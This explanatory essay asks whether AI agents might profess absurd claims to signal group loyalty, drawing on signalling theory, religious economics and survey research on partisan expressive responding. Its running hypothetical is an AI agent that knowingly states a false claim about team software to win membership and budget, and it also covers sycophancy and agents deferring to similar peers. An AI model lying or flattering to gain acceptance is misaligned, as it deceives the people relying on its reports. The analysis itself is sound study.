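# Could AI agents profess absurd positions to show which side they are on?

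## The question and the ideas it rests on

People sometimes profess claims that outsiders find absurd, such as that the losing candidate is still secretly president, or that a god is three persons and also one. One explanation, from philosophy and evolutionary psychology, is that professing such claims shows which side the speaker is on, and that the absurdity helps. AI agents now talk to one another and to people who rate their answers, so they could in principle face a similar pressure to show which side they are on.

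Suppose several AI agents do programming jobs on an online marketplace and pool their computing budget. Another agent, whose operator has told it to find a team, applies to join. The team plans its work with software whose log, which every applicant can read, records 40 failures in the last 400 jobs. The applicant writes that the software has never failed, which anyone reading the log could see is false. The team lets the applicant in and gives it a share of the budget. A rival applicant that reported a ten per cent failure rate keeps working alone.

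No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents learn to do this. The idea comes from work on humans, and the evolutionary psychologist Tooby states it most compactly in the essay *Coalitional Instincts* (2017). A coalition here is a set of agents or people who treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Tooby argues that newcomers earn a place in a coalition by showing that they support it over its rivals. True and useful statements are poor evidence of this support, because "any honest person might say them regardless of coalitional loyalty". For example, an applicant that reports the ten per cent failure rate has shown only that it can read a log. Strange or exaggerated claims are better evidence, because a non-member would have no reason to make them. The essay offers no data. A philosophy paper, *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, develops the idea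 into the hypothesis that groups often embrace beliefs that outsiders view as absurd as a way of signalling commitment. Whether a statement can prove commitment depends on what an uncommitted speaker would lose by making it.

### Agents, and how training changes what they say

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. In a language-model agent, software treats some of the model's text as commands, such as to run a search or send a message. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the prompt, and calls the model again. When several agents interact, what one agent writes becomes part of the others' prompts, and their responses affect what the first agent can get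 done. If the agents also choose whom to work with, an agent can benefit from being accepted by the others.

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to please anyone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good answers and on human preferences. For tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, they also train it on the result of the check.

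Training on preferences and training on checks both use a reward, which is a number that scores an output. The training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. With a checkable task the score comes from the check. With preference training it comes, at one remove, from people. A person sees two answers to the same query and picks the better one. After many such picks, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer y a score r(y) that predicts the picks. The usual assumption, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model:

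P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

If two answers have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either one, and a one-point lead means the person picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version.

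That formula has no term for truth. Accurate answers score well if raters reliably prefer them, but so does a slogan if the raters belong to a group that likes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the environment in preference training as "partly social". Group loyalty doesn't affect a program that checks code, but other agents can bring the social element back. Suppose the marketplace agent is rewarded for the number of jobs it completes, and only team members have the budget to complete many. Then whatever gets the agent onto the team is rewarded too, even though every job has an objective test.

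### Professing, answering in private, and acting

The applicant's sentence about the software is a professed position, meaning a view the agent states, whether or not it would give the same answer in private or act on it. A private answer is what the same model says when no one who might treat it differently as a result will see the reply. What the agent acts on shows in its choices, such as whether it double-checks the software's plans before spending its budget on them. The signalling idea is interesting mainly because these three can differ.

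Westra (2023), in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, distinguishes epistemic beliefs, which we attribute to people to predict what they will do, from symbolic beliefs, which display a social identity and which a community polices. In the example of an epistemic belief, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and Sally looks in the basket when she returns. If someone showed her the marble in the box, she would change her mind and nobody would hold it against her. In the example of a symbolic belief, George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, tells a television interviewer during Joe Biden's presidency that Donald Trump is still running the government and the military. When the interviewer asks whether Trump is then to blame for what happened in Afghanistan, George says no. Westra expects that fellow believers would accuse George of disloyalty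 if he gave way.

People like George may not be lying. Westra takes no firm position on George's state of mind. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, thinks that some reports of bizarre beliefs are insincere, but that in other cases people may be mistaking something they imagine for something they believe.

The question assumes that a language model has a private view that its public statements can depart from. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way to check this. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For each case they prompted a model in 16 different ways, sometimes requesting a probability and sometimes a decision or a bet. From some of the replies they inferred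 a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other replies. For highly capable models, this number ranked those other replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

So if a strong model tells its team one thing and bets on another, the mismatch needs explaining, whereas in a weak model it may be noise. But the prompts varied the question and the stakes, not the audience. The audience is hard to vary without changing anything else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes what a model believes, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An experimenter who deletes the team from the prompt to get the model's private answer may also change its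 belief, not just its incentive.

### What counts as absurd

Groups often disagree about which positions are absurd. Seabright (2019), in *On the origins of enchantment*, notes that writers on religion call a belief "counter-empirical" in three senses and do not always distinguish them. The belief may go against the evidence as the observer sees it, as other people in the believer's own society see it, or as the believer sees it in other, similar contexts. Modern readers find it ridiculous to think that spirits leave the body in sleep and fly about, but Seabright argues that this was not an unreasonable reading of the evidence available before there was a science of the brain.

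A professed position is absurd only if it is improbable on the speaker's evidence and outsiders see it that way. A language-model agent's evidence includes what it learned in training and what is in its prompt. If the applicant had never seen the log, and three teammates had assured it that the software was flawless, its statement would be false but not absurd. Outsiders' views matter because a claim that nobody finds odd does not set the speaker apart from honest strangers. If the applicant had claimed a failure rate of nine per cent where the log shows ten, it would have contradicted its evidence, but hardly anyone would have noticed.

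### What makes a statement an affiliation signal

Lots of things reveal which group somebody belongs to without being signals. The write-up of a podcast interview with a philosopher, Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, separates signals, whose function is to convey information, from cues, which convey it by accident. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, has a fuller definition: a signal is something successfully designed or selected to communicate information, so that a receiver detects it, in order to modify the receiver's behaviour. Applied to group membership, this gives three conditions. A professed position is an affiliation signal if

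- an audience treats the speaker better for the statement,
- the statement marks the speaker as a member in that audience's eyes, and
- the speaker makes the statement because of that treatment.

An agent that earns a tip for a good joke gets better treatment, but the joke does not mark it as a member of any group. Agents from one developer may share verbal habits that reveal their origin, and other agents may favour them for it. Those habits are only a cue, not a signal, unless they exist partly because they earn that favour.

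The word "because" does not require a scheming agent that has worked out what the team would like to hear. Suppose that during training the applicant goes through many thousands of applications and occasionally, more or less by chance, writes that the software has never failed. Teams accept those applications more often, which leads to higher reward, and each time the training procedure makes the sentence slightly more likely. By the end of training, the agent says it routinely because of how teams treated agents that said it, but it need not know this.

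Signalling theory explicitly allows for this. Funkhouser counts biological evolution, the spread of culture and individual learning as alternative ways for a belief to acquire a signalling function. *Explaining costly religious practices* names the two assumptions that signalling explanations make: senders and receivers get payoffs, and their strategies shift over time towards better payoffs. Natural selection, choice or learning can cause that shift. There is a proof for the simplest case. In a Lewis signalling game, one player sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals. The other player sees only the signal and picks one of two acts, and both win if the act fits the state. The signals mean nothing at the start. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* reports that players who simply repeat whatever has succeeded end up, with probability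 1, using the signals as a working code. This shows that signals can arise without a plan, but the two players in that game want the same thing. An applicant with no loyalty to the team has good reason to sound loyal, so the proof leaves open whether a signal of membership would stay honest.

Funkhouser extends the logic to artificial systems, arguing that it applies wherever agents repeatedly meet in situations that reward them for sharing their thoughts. Funkhouser describes the argument as analytical and uses self-driving cars, weapons systems and blockchains as examples, but does not discuss language models that apply to join a team.

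None of this requires the speaker to be insincere. Funkhouser writes on his research page, *The Signaling Mind*, that beliefs that work as signals are "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". An agent could therefore give the absurd answer in private as well as in public and still satisfy all three conditions, which makes the signaling much harder to detect.

Seabright agrees that reciting a creed was supposed to show whose side the believer was on. The Greek word for a creed, *symbolon*, originally referred to a way of verifying someone's identity by matching two halves of a broken object. But Seabright thinks most counter-empirical beliefs are a by-product of membership, which people pick up after joining for other reasons. If teams of agents work the same way, their members will pick up absurd positions after joining, and professing those positions will have played no part in their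 admission.

### Other explanations of the same words

An agent that writes "the software has never failed" may be doing something much more ordinary than signalling.

- It may be ignorant, since current systems still fabricate information.
- It may have updated in context, revising its answer because of information in its prompt, and models do this rather freely: in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), twelve of fourteen models accepted more than 65% of rumours pieced together from truthful fragments.
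- It may be playing a role or imitating human text, and writing what a loyal team member in its training data would write.
- It may be conforming, that is, copying what it has seen others do or say, which is how *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) explains the favouritism that agents show towards their own group.
- It may be sycophantic, agreeing with or praising a user beyond what the evidence supports.

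Sycophancy is the closest idea to signalling, because approval can reward both. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic when the user gives a cue, such as a stated opinion, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the response less grounded in evidence or less likely to correct the user. By this rule, a model that changes its answer because the user has supplied good new evidence is not sycophantic. The applicant's sentence might well be sycophantic if the team had been praising its software all morning. If nobody had mentioned the software and the applicant volunteered the claim, the label would be less natural, though it could still apply because Li and colleagues also count implicit cues. A sycophantic answer follows the opinion of the person asking, whereas an affiliation signal follows a position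 that marks membership of a group, even if the listener has expressed no view.

Some published results that resemble affiliation signals also fit several of these explanations. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas and found that they accepted incorrect answers much more often from peers with similar identities than from dissimilar ones. The agents could be role-playing, since people in the training data trust their own kind. They could also be updating their beliefs because they treat similar peers as better informed. Their behavior would count as signalling only if they accepted the wrong answers because doing so gets them better treatment, which the finding doesn't establish.

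One explanation can also turn into another over time. An agent might first produce its team's absurd sentence by imitating things people have written. If teams then favour the agents that produce it, and training rewards the result, the same sentence persists because of that favour and has become a signal.

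## How a costly statement can prove commitment

If teams favour agents that say the software has never failed, agents with no loyalty can easily learn to say it too. Once enough of them do, a team learns nothing from hearing it and has no reason to keep rewarding it. A statement can keep proving commitment only if something, usually thought to be cost, stops uncommitted agents from making it.

### Why the costs have to differ

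Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them, but can see how much education they have. In its example, a poor worker produces 1 and a good worker produces 2, regardless of education. An amount y of education costs a poor worker y, counting money, time and misery, but costs a good worker only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker who gets y* nets 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 available without education if y* is above 1. A good worker nets 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So with any threshold between 1 and 2, only good workers get the education, which confirms the employer's belief about them and keeps the arrangement in place.

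The arrangement works only because education costs the good workers less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

An honest signal can also leave all the workers worse off than if nobody had signalled. If half the workers are good and the employer ignores education, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With the education threshold at 1.5, good workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education, and poor workers get 1.

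The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals, the handicap principle, in 1975, and Alan Grafen formalized it mathematically in 1990. The standard example is the peacock's tail. As Bruner explains in *Assertions* (2024), the tail burdens every male, but presumably burdens males with poor genes more, so females can infer something about a male's genes from a splendid tail.

To apply this to the team of programming agents, let b be what membership is worth. Two kinds of applicant want it. A committed applicant means to stay and work for the team. An opportunist means to use the team's budget and leave when something better turns up. A statement separates them, meaning that only the committed ones make it, if

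cost to a committed applicant < b < cost to an opportunist

If everyone makes the statement, or no one does, the applicants are pooling, and the team cannot tell them apart.

| Value of membership (b) | Cost to a committed applicant | Cost to an opportunist | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 15 | Only the committed |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Everyone |
| 20 | 4 | 15 | Everyone |
| 10 | 12 | 15 | No one |

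If membership is worth 10, and saying the sentence costs a committed applicant 4 and an opportunist 15, the committed applicant gains 6 by speaking. The opportunist would lose 5 and so keeps quiet, which means the team can trust the sentence. If no outsider hears the sentence, saying it costs nothing, and it becomes cheap talk that any applicant will produce. If membership is worth 20, the same costs no longer separate the two, because an opportunist also gains 5 by speaking. A group can therefore make its own loyalty test useless by becoming more attractive to join. If the cost is too high even for committed applicants, nobody speaks, and the team learns nothing from the silence.

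The table assumes that membership is worth the same to everybody, but it may not be. *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018), a review of the economics of religious groups, describes a model in which every member faces the same cost. The cost still keeps out opportunists, because committed people value membership more. If joining the team is worth 12 to a committed applicant and 8 to an opportunist, a cost of 10 deters only the opportunist.

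### Where a sentence gets its cost

A sentence takes almost no effort to produce, so most of the harm to the speaker has to come from how others react. These reactions normally favour the truth. Bruner discusses a dispute between two philosophers, Mitchell Green and Peter Graham, about why an assertion is evidence of what the speaker believes. Both think it matters that speakers lose credibility when others catch them in a falsehood. Graham calls this threat a deterrent. It works only if listeners can check the statement and can punish the speaker enough to outweigh the gain from lying. Honest speakers lose nothing under a deterrent, whereas a handicap such as the peacock's tail burdens honest senders too.

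Bruner thinks that deterrents to lying often provide weak evidence of what a speaker believes. In one example, Alf wants Betty to invest in his bakery and tells her that the market is good. Checking takes effort, so Betty doesn't always do it, and Alf sometimes lies as a result. With one set of numbers, Betty starts out 66% sure that Alf believes the market is good, and hearing him say so raises this only to 66.44%.

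The team can quickly check an absurd profession of loyalty against the log and see that it is false, but it does not punish the applicant. Outsiders can also read the log, and they conclude that the applicant is a fool or a liar and take their work elsewhere. Committed applicants lose this work too, whether or not the team lets them in. In that respect, the absurd profession is more like the peacock's tail than like Alf's assurance.

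Graham also holds that a handicap reliably shows only the quality it wastes. An absurdly expensive truck shows wealth because buying it uses up wealth. The applicant wastes its reputation among outsiders, so it shows that it can do without outsiders.

This gives the costs of 4 and 15 a possible meaning. Suppose the false sentence loses the speaker every job that outside clients would have offered, and each job is worth 1. A committed applicant, which plans to work with the team from now on, would have taken only 4 outside jobs. An opportunist, which plans to move on, would have taken 15. (Whether real AI agents have this much outside standing to lose is a separate question.)

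A true statement cannot prove commitment. If the applicant reports the ten per cent failure rate, no client thinks less of the applicant, so both kinds of applicant lose nothing by saying it. A plausible falsehood, such as nine per cent, fails for the same reason, as does an outrageous falsehood told to the team in private.

People often confuse this argument with a simpler one. Melting Asphalt's *Religious Beliefs are Shibboleths*, a blog essay, argues that only crazy beliefs can distinguish the members of a community. Tooby makes a similar point about newcomers, that a non-member has no reason to say anything so strange. But the same is true of a password. No outsider will recite a random string of digits by chance, yet an opportunist who overhears the string can repeat it without losing anything. Strangeness makes a statement distinctive, but the statement must also be costly to stop opportunists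 from copying it.

The word "only" in the essay is also too strong. Anything that outsiders hold against the speaker could signal commitment, including an insult to a rival team or a ridiculous hat. Absurd claims do have practical advantages, since anyone can invent one on the spot and make it as extreme as the occasion requires. They may also have other uses. Petersen (2020), in *Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and Functions of Falsehood*, lists three functions that false information may have in a conflict between groups: signalling commitment, mobilising the group against its rivals, and coordinating members' attention. An exaggerated story about a rival's crimes could do either of the last two without making outsiders think less of the teller.

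### Williams's hypothesis

In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, the philosopher Daniel Williams developed the argument about outsiders into a hypothesis about human belief. Hear This Idea wrote up an earlier interview in which he reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Belonging to a group brings prestige, material rewards and protection.
2. Members are more inclined to accept people who seem to share the group's beliefs. Nobody can see a belief directly, but others can usually infer it from what a person says and does.
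3. A belief marks someone as a member only if outsiders have little reason to hold it. This favours beliefs with no good evidence behind them.
4. Outsiders stigmatise people who hold such beliefs, especially if the belief is wildly at odds with the evidence. Putting up with the stigma is a strong sign of loyalty.
5. An individual often loses very little by being wrong, particularly about politics.
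6. People therefore come to hold some absurd beliefs because of how others will treat them, usually without realising it.

An affiliation signal, as defined earlier, need not be sincere. Williams accepts that people often pretend to believe what they profess, but points out that pretending has drawbacks. A liar has to remember which lies he has told and to whom, and probably feels uncomfortable about lying, so it may be easier to actually believe the claim.

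Williams also thinks that people can talk themselves into a belief only if they can find some plausible-sounding reason for it. For believers, then, the claim has to be silly enough to put off outsiders but defensible enough to accept. Someone who merely professes the claim does not need to find it defensible, so if the hypothesis is right, the most extreme statements should often come from people who do not believe them.

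Williams suggests four signs that a belief serves as a signal, though none is conclusive alone. Such beliefs should be specific to a group, and people should advertise them. They should be most common among those with the most to gain from showing loyalty, such as low-status members. They should also be oddly disconnected from the person's other beliefs and behavior. For example, many people profess to believe in an eternal hell but still commit the sins they say lead there.

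Group-specific and widely advertised beliefs do little to rule out other explanations. A group whose members all read the same unreliable newspaper would also have peculiar beliefs and talk about them. The prediction about low-status members is more useful, because a bad newspaper should mislead secure members about as easily as insecure ones. But it also suggests that an absurd claim may reveal need more than devotion. For someone desperate for acceptance, b is very large, and even an opportunist will make the claim if b is large enough. The group may not mind whether a member is devoted or only needs acceptance, as long as the need lasts.

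### Signals and commitments

Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, distinguish two meanings of commitment. Subjective commitment is valuing a course of action for its own sake. Objective commitment is having done something that will leave one worse off for changing course. One of their imaginary suicide bombers is full of hatred for his enemy but could still falter at the last moment. Another has already recorded a video announcing the attack, so whether he goes through with it depends less on his feelings, because he and his family will be ostracized if he backs out.

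A signal reveals what the sender is already like, whereas an objective commitment changes the sender's later options. Fessler and Quintelier complain that writers on group loyalty often fail to separate the two. A cash entry fee is a signal but not much of a commitment. It may put off the half-hearted, but once a member has paid, the money is gone whether the member stays or leaves. A gang tattoo on the face is also a commitment, because the wearer cannot pass as neutral when gangs fight.

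The false sentence about the software can reveal who is loyal, and it can also give members a reason to act loyally. When membership is worth 20 and everyone says the sentence, it doesn't reveal who is loyal. But every speaker, including the opportunists, has given up its outside jobs by saying it, and an opportunist with nowhere else to go has a good reason to behave like a loyal member. The team could therefore sensibly keep requiring the sentence even when it is no longer informative.

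A statement commits the speaker less than a tattoo does, though, because the speaker can retract it, and outsiders may forgive it, forget it or never hear of it. Fessler and Quintelier argue that rejecting other suitors commits a woman to the one she prefers only if she had few suitors to begin with. Similarly, an applicant that has put off fifty clients in a market of ten thousand has given up few of its alternatives.

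A commitment can be useful because it closes off only some outsiders. Carvalho interprets the recent spread of veiling among educated Muslim women this way. A woman in a headscarf can hardly walk into a bar, but she can still study and work where schools and employers tolerate the headscarf. This lets her take up opportunities outside her community while reassuring it about her behaviour. The veil stops serving both purposes if employers start to discriminate against veiled women, or if it becomes so ordinary that nobody expects anything of its wearer.

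### Strange demands in religious groups

Economists worked out much of this for religious groups, which often make demands that look pointless to outsiders. These groups face the problem of free riders, people who enjoy what a group provides without contributing. Carvalho gives the example of the Summer of Love in 1967, when students in San Francisco gave away food, clothing and medical care. The students returned the next year, joined by people who only wanted the free things, and the movement collapsed.

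Iannaccone (1992) showed in *Sacrifice and Stigma* that rational members may be better off in a group that imposes stigma, self-sacrifice and bizarre restrictions. The first of two mechanisms is screening, which is the separating condition again. A group that makes its members look ridiculous will attract few people who only want benefits such as food.

The second mechanism, substitution, works on people who have already joined. Suppose each of five members can spend an hour working for the group, which yields 1 to every member, or an hour working outside, which yields 3 to that member alone. Each does better outside, so they all work outside and get 3 each. If the group then requires a haircut so peculiar that an hour outside yields only 0.5, each member does better working for the group. They now get 5 each, even though the haircut itself produces nothing. In *Religious extremism*, Iannaccone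 and Berman give the example of a church that bans dances, films, gambling, drink and worldly friendships, which makes a church social the highlight of the week.

Some laboratory evidence supports this. Carvalho reports an experiment by Aimone and colleagues in which people played a game with a similar structure. Some chose to join groups that taxed private investment, and the members of those groups benefited, mostly because of screening.

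Iannaccone and Berman expect strict groups to appeal mainly to people with limited opportunities elsewhere, who have less to lose. This is a drawback for any group that wants talented members. A programming agent with many satisfied clients would lose more by saying the absurd sentence than a mediocre agent would, so a team that required it might turn away the best applicants and keep the ones nobody else would hire.

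They also argue that outside money upsets the balance between what a group offers and what it demands, much as raising b from 10 to 20 does in the table. A subsidized group has to demand more sacrifice to keep free riders out. Their example is the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where men extended their religious studies by about a decade during thirty years of growing subsidies. That fits the model, but the subsidies could also have lengthened the studies simply by making them affordable.

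Most of these examples concern conduct, such as dress and diet. Carvalho argues that economists have neglected the difficulty of entertaining "weird" beliefs. Some people find an exotic belief easier to entertain than others do, so those who join a group that holds it can expect to meet people like themselves. This mechanism relies on psychological differences between people and can work without outsiders' contempt.

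The anthropologist Henrich offers a rival account of religious sacrifice in *The evolution of costly displays*. He argues that costly displays help a belief spread by persuading learners that the speaker means what he says. If Henrich is right, the important audience for a martyr is potential converts, rather than group members deciding whom to trust. An absurd statement would be a poor display of this kind, because it needs a costly deed to back it up.

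### How the cost can run away

In theory, a signal that everyone sends should die out, because nobody learns anything from it. Yet many groups expect every member to go through the same costly rite. Lie-Panis and Dessalles (2023), in *Runaway signals*, suggest that outrage can keep such displays going. People who have sent a signal want others to notice, and they can attract notice by denouncing someone who has not sent it. For example, a person who is fasting might draw attention to a neighbour who is secretly eating, which advertises their own fast and hurts the neighbour.

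In their model, people who send the signal compete for followers, and each follower is worth s. The signal costs the least committed person the most. Anyone who has sent it can pay a little extra to express outrage, and the target loses h. Without outrage, the signal separates people as long as it costs the least committed person more than s. With outrage, everyone ends up sending it if

cost of the signal to the least committed person + cost of outrage < s + 2√(hs)

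Suppose s is 10, the least committed person's cost is 15 and the cost of outrage is 1. Without outrage, the least committed stay silent because 15 is more than 10. If the target of outrage loses only 2.5, the left-hand side is 16 and the right-hand side is 20, so everyone speaks.

Such a small harm is enough because the outrage falls on fewer people as the signal spreads. When half the group sends the signal, there is one outraged member per holdout, and each holdout loses 2.5 on average. When nine-tenths send it, there are nine per holdout, and the average loss rises to 22.5. Once everyone sends it, the signal attracts no extra followers, but the first person to stop would be an obvious target.

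The most committed members now look like everybody else. They can benefit from adopting a costlier signal and directing their outrage at those who keep the old one. A team might first say that the software has never failed, then that it cannot fail, and then that rivals forged the log, losing more clients each time. Lie-Panis and Dessalles simulated four levels of signal, and simple learning agents moved up to the highest level when s and h were large enough. If each step adds the same cost, nothing in the model stops the escalation. Lie-Panis and Dessalles expect that in reality each step costs more than the last, so eventually even the most committed members gain nothing by going further.

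In the model, only people who have sent the signal can express outrage. This assumption is doubtful for fasting, since someone who secretly eats can still denounce others for doing so. It is more reasonable for absurd claims, because someone who publicly attacks a doubter has more or less made the claim already. The paper has no data on real groups, and Lie-Panis and Dessalles describe it as a proof of concept.

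### The cost of being wrong

The main objection is that a group that says false things may act on them. If the team comes to believe that its software never fails, it will stop checking the software's plans, and a rival team that estimates the failure rate honestly will complete more jobs. Groups with absurd beliefs should therefore lose out in the long run.

The usual reply is that most of the absurd claims make little practical difference. A hunter needs to know where the deer go, for example, but can survive being wrong about where the spirit goes at night. Seabright argues that most counter-empirical religious beliefs are optional most of the time, and that beliefs on which foragers' survival may depend are not very counter-empirical compared with the alternatives available to them. The Melting Asphalt essay adds that crazy religious beliefs mostly make no concrete predictions and do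 not lead to obviously harmful behaviour.

Williams says something similar about politics. One person's opinion on climate change will almost certainly not affect the climate, so that person can safely hold whatever opinion their friends prefer. But this shows only that holding the belief does little harm to each individual. If millions of people deny climate change to stay on good terms with their friends, governments may do less about it, and then everyone is worse off. So the reply explains why individuals adopt such claims better than it explains why the groups that demand them survive.

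Some beliefs also harm the people who hold them. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, refuse blood transfusions that could save their lives. An extract on the blog Ethical Psychology suggests that the benefits of such a belief may outweigh the harm for some people, perhaps the especially devout. But if harmless beliefs survive because they are harmless, and harmful ones because they prove devotion, the theory can explain any belief unless someone finds an independent way to measure the benefits.

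Believing the claim about the software would harm the team's work, since the team relies on the software for planning. Its members could avoid most of the damage by saying that the software never fails while still double-checking their plans. Williams predicts this kind of disconnection between words and conduct. It would be hard to maintain if new members read the sentence in their prompts and took it literally.

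## Do people profess beliefs to show allegiance?

A team that says its software never fails, but double-checks every plan, does not believe what it says. Political scientists have spent about two decades trying to find out how often people do something similar in surveys. They call it expressive responding, which means supporting one's side by giving an answer one does not believe. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where Democrats and Republicans disagree even about simple facts, such as whether unemployment has gone up.

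### Two photographs

On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, though photographs plainly showed otherwise. Over the next two days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017). They showed half of the respondents two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's crowd and one of the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration, and asked which had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of nonvoters.

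The other half had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong. That could be an honest mistake, since somebody who had never seen the photographs and thought Trump was popular would guess that the bigger crowd was his. The same mistake can't explain wrong answers about which crowd was bigger, because people could see the answer in the photographs. On that question, 85% of Trump voters were right and 15% were wrong. If 2 or 3% of people get even an easy question wrong through carelessness, roughly 12% of Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false.

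Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the experiment more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller. Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, reports that the study had 1,018 participants and that strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who only leaned Republican. Participants who chose the wrong photograph were also more likely to endorse the claim that Obama is the Antichrist. *The Partisan Brain* mentions the inauguration photographs while discussing how party loyalty shapes perception of facts, but loyalty seems unlikely to make a sparse crowd look dense.

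People sometimes misreport their own habits, which they are unlikely to be ignorant of. After Trump attacked voting by mail in 2020, researchers asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared the answers with official records. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail claimed they usually voted in person. Many Trump supporters repeated his criticisms of mail-in voting but, as Dolan notes, kept voting by mail.

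### Paying for correct answers

For most topics there is no photograph, so researchers usually offer money for correct answers. Suppose a Republican knows that unemployment fell under Obama but enjoys saying that it rose. If a correct answer earns a dollar, anyone who says that it rose forgoes the dollar, and some people will answer correctly to get it. Prior, Sood and Khanna published experiments of this kind in 2015, as did Bullock and three colleagues. Peterson and Iyengar later tried the method on more divisive questions. Malka and Adelman list the results in *Expressive Survey Responding*.

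| Experiment | Reward for a correct answer | Partisan gap without reward | Partisan gap with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | $1 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | $2 | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | An entry in a draw for $200 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | 10 cents to $1 | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| Peterson and Iyengar, 2018–19 | 50 cents | 32 | 22 |
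| Peterson and Iyengar, 2020, on COVID-19 | $1 | 21 | 18 |

Prior and colleagues measure the gap as the percentage of answers that err in favour of the respondent's party minus the percentage that err against it. The other studies measure it as the distance between Democratic and Republican answers, as a percentage of the scale. The first drop in the table is borderline significant, and the last is not significant.

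In the 2008 experiment by Prior and colleagues, when the questions did not mention the president, asking people to be accurate cut the gap to 3.4, slightly lower than paying them $2 did. When the questions mentioned that the economic changes had happened under George W. Bush, neither the money nor the appeal made any difference. Perhaps naming Bush made cheering for or against him worth more than $2, or perhaps it reminded people of what they really thought.

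Across 44 American studies that used payment or other methods to reduce expressive responding, the average partisan gap shrank from about 19% of the scale to about 14%. Payment removed about a third of the gap, more than most of the other methods did. So expressive responding accounts for a modest share of the disagreement, at least as far as these methods can detect it.

Bullock and colleagues also paid some respondents in the 2012 experiment for answering "don't know", at between a fifth and a third of the reward for a correct answer. These respondents chose "don't know" nearly half the time, and the partisan gap fell to 2.8. Part of the fall occurred because the researchers counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. Still, the result suggests that many partisans had no real opinion and had been giving whatever answer suited their party.

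The newest experiment found much less insincerity. After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became far more optimistic about the economy and Democrats far more pessimistic, so both might have been professing these views out of loyalty. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the political scientist Matthew Graham tested this in spring 2025. He asked more than 2,800 adults to forecast economic statistics that the government had not yet released, so nobody could look up the answers, and offered some of them $2 for each correct forecast. Republicans' forecasts were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats' without the payment and 0.38 with it, which is not a significant change. Those offered money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but they wrote down much the same reasons as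 the others.

How far people's answers show allegiance depends on the topic, even within one survey. In April 2020 Allcott and colleagues asked 2,000 people to predict how many new COVID-19 cases the country would confirm that month, and what percentage of the public would approve of Trump's handling of the pandemic. Some had a chance to win up to $100 for a close guess. The money roughly halved the partisan gap in predictions of Trump's approval but did not shrink the gap on cases. Predicting high approval for the president is a more direct way of cheering for him than predicting a number of infections.

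### Rumours that survive the tests

Adam Berinsky, another political scientist, tested two claims more absurd than a wrong unemployment figure: that Obama is a Muslim, and that the Bush administration was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. In one of the surveys that Malka and Adelman summarise, 34% of Republicans endorsed the first claim and 21% of Democrats endorsed the second. Other respondents first read a note explaining that some people endorse such statements only to say something bad about a politician, and urging them to answer truthfully. Their figures were almost the same, at 34% and 20%.

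Berinsky then tested whether people would still endorse a rumour if doing so made the survey longer. Some Democrats were told that endorsing the rumour about the attacks would bring five more minutes of questions, and 26.7% of them endorsed it, against 35.7% of those given no such warning. But when rejecting the rumour brought the extra questions, endorsement rose to 41.3%, so some people were choosing whichever answer let them finish sooner. After subtracting them, Berinsky estimated that 3.5% of Democrats were responding expressively. The same calculation for Republicans and the Obama rumour gave an estimate of about zero.

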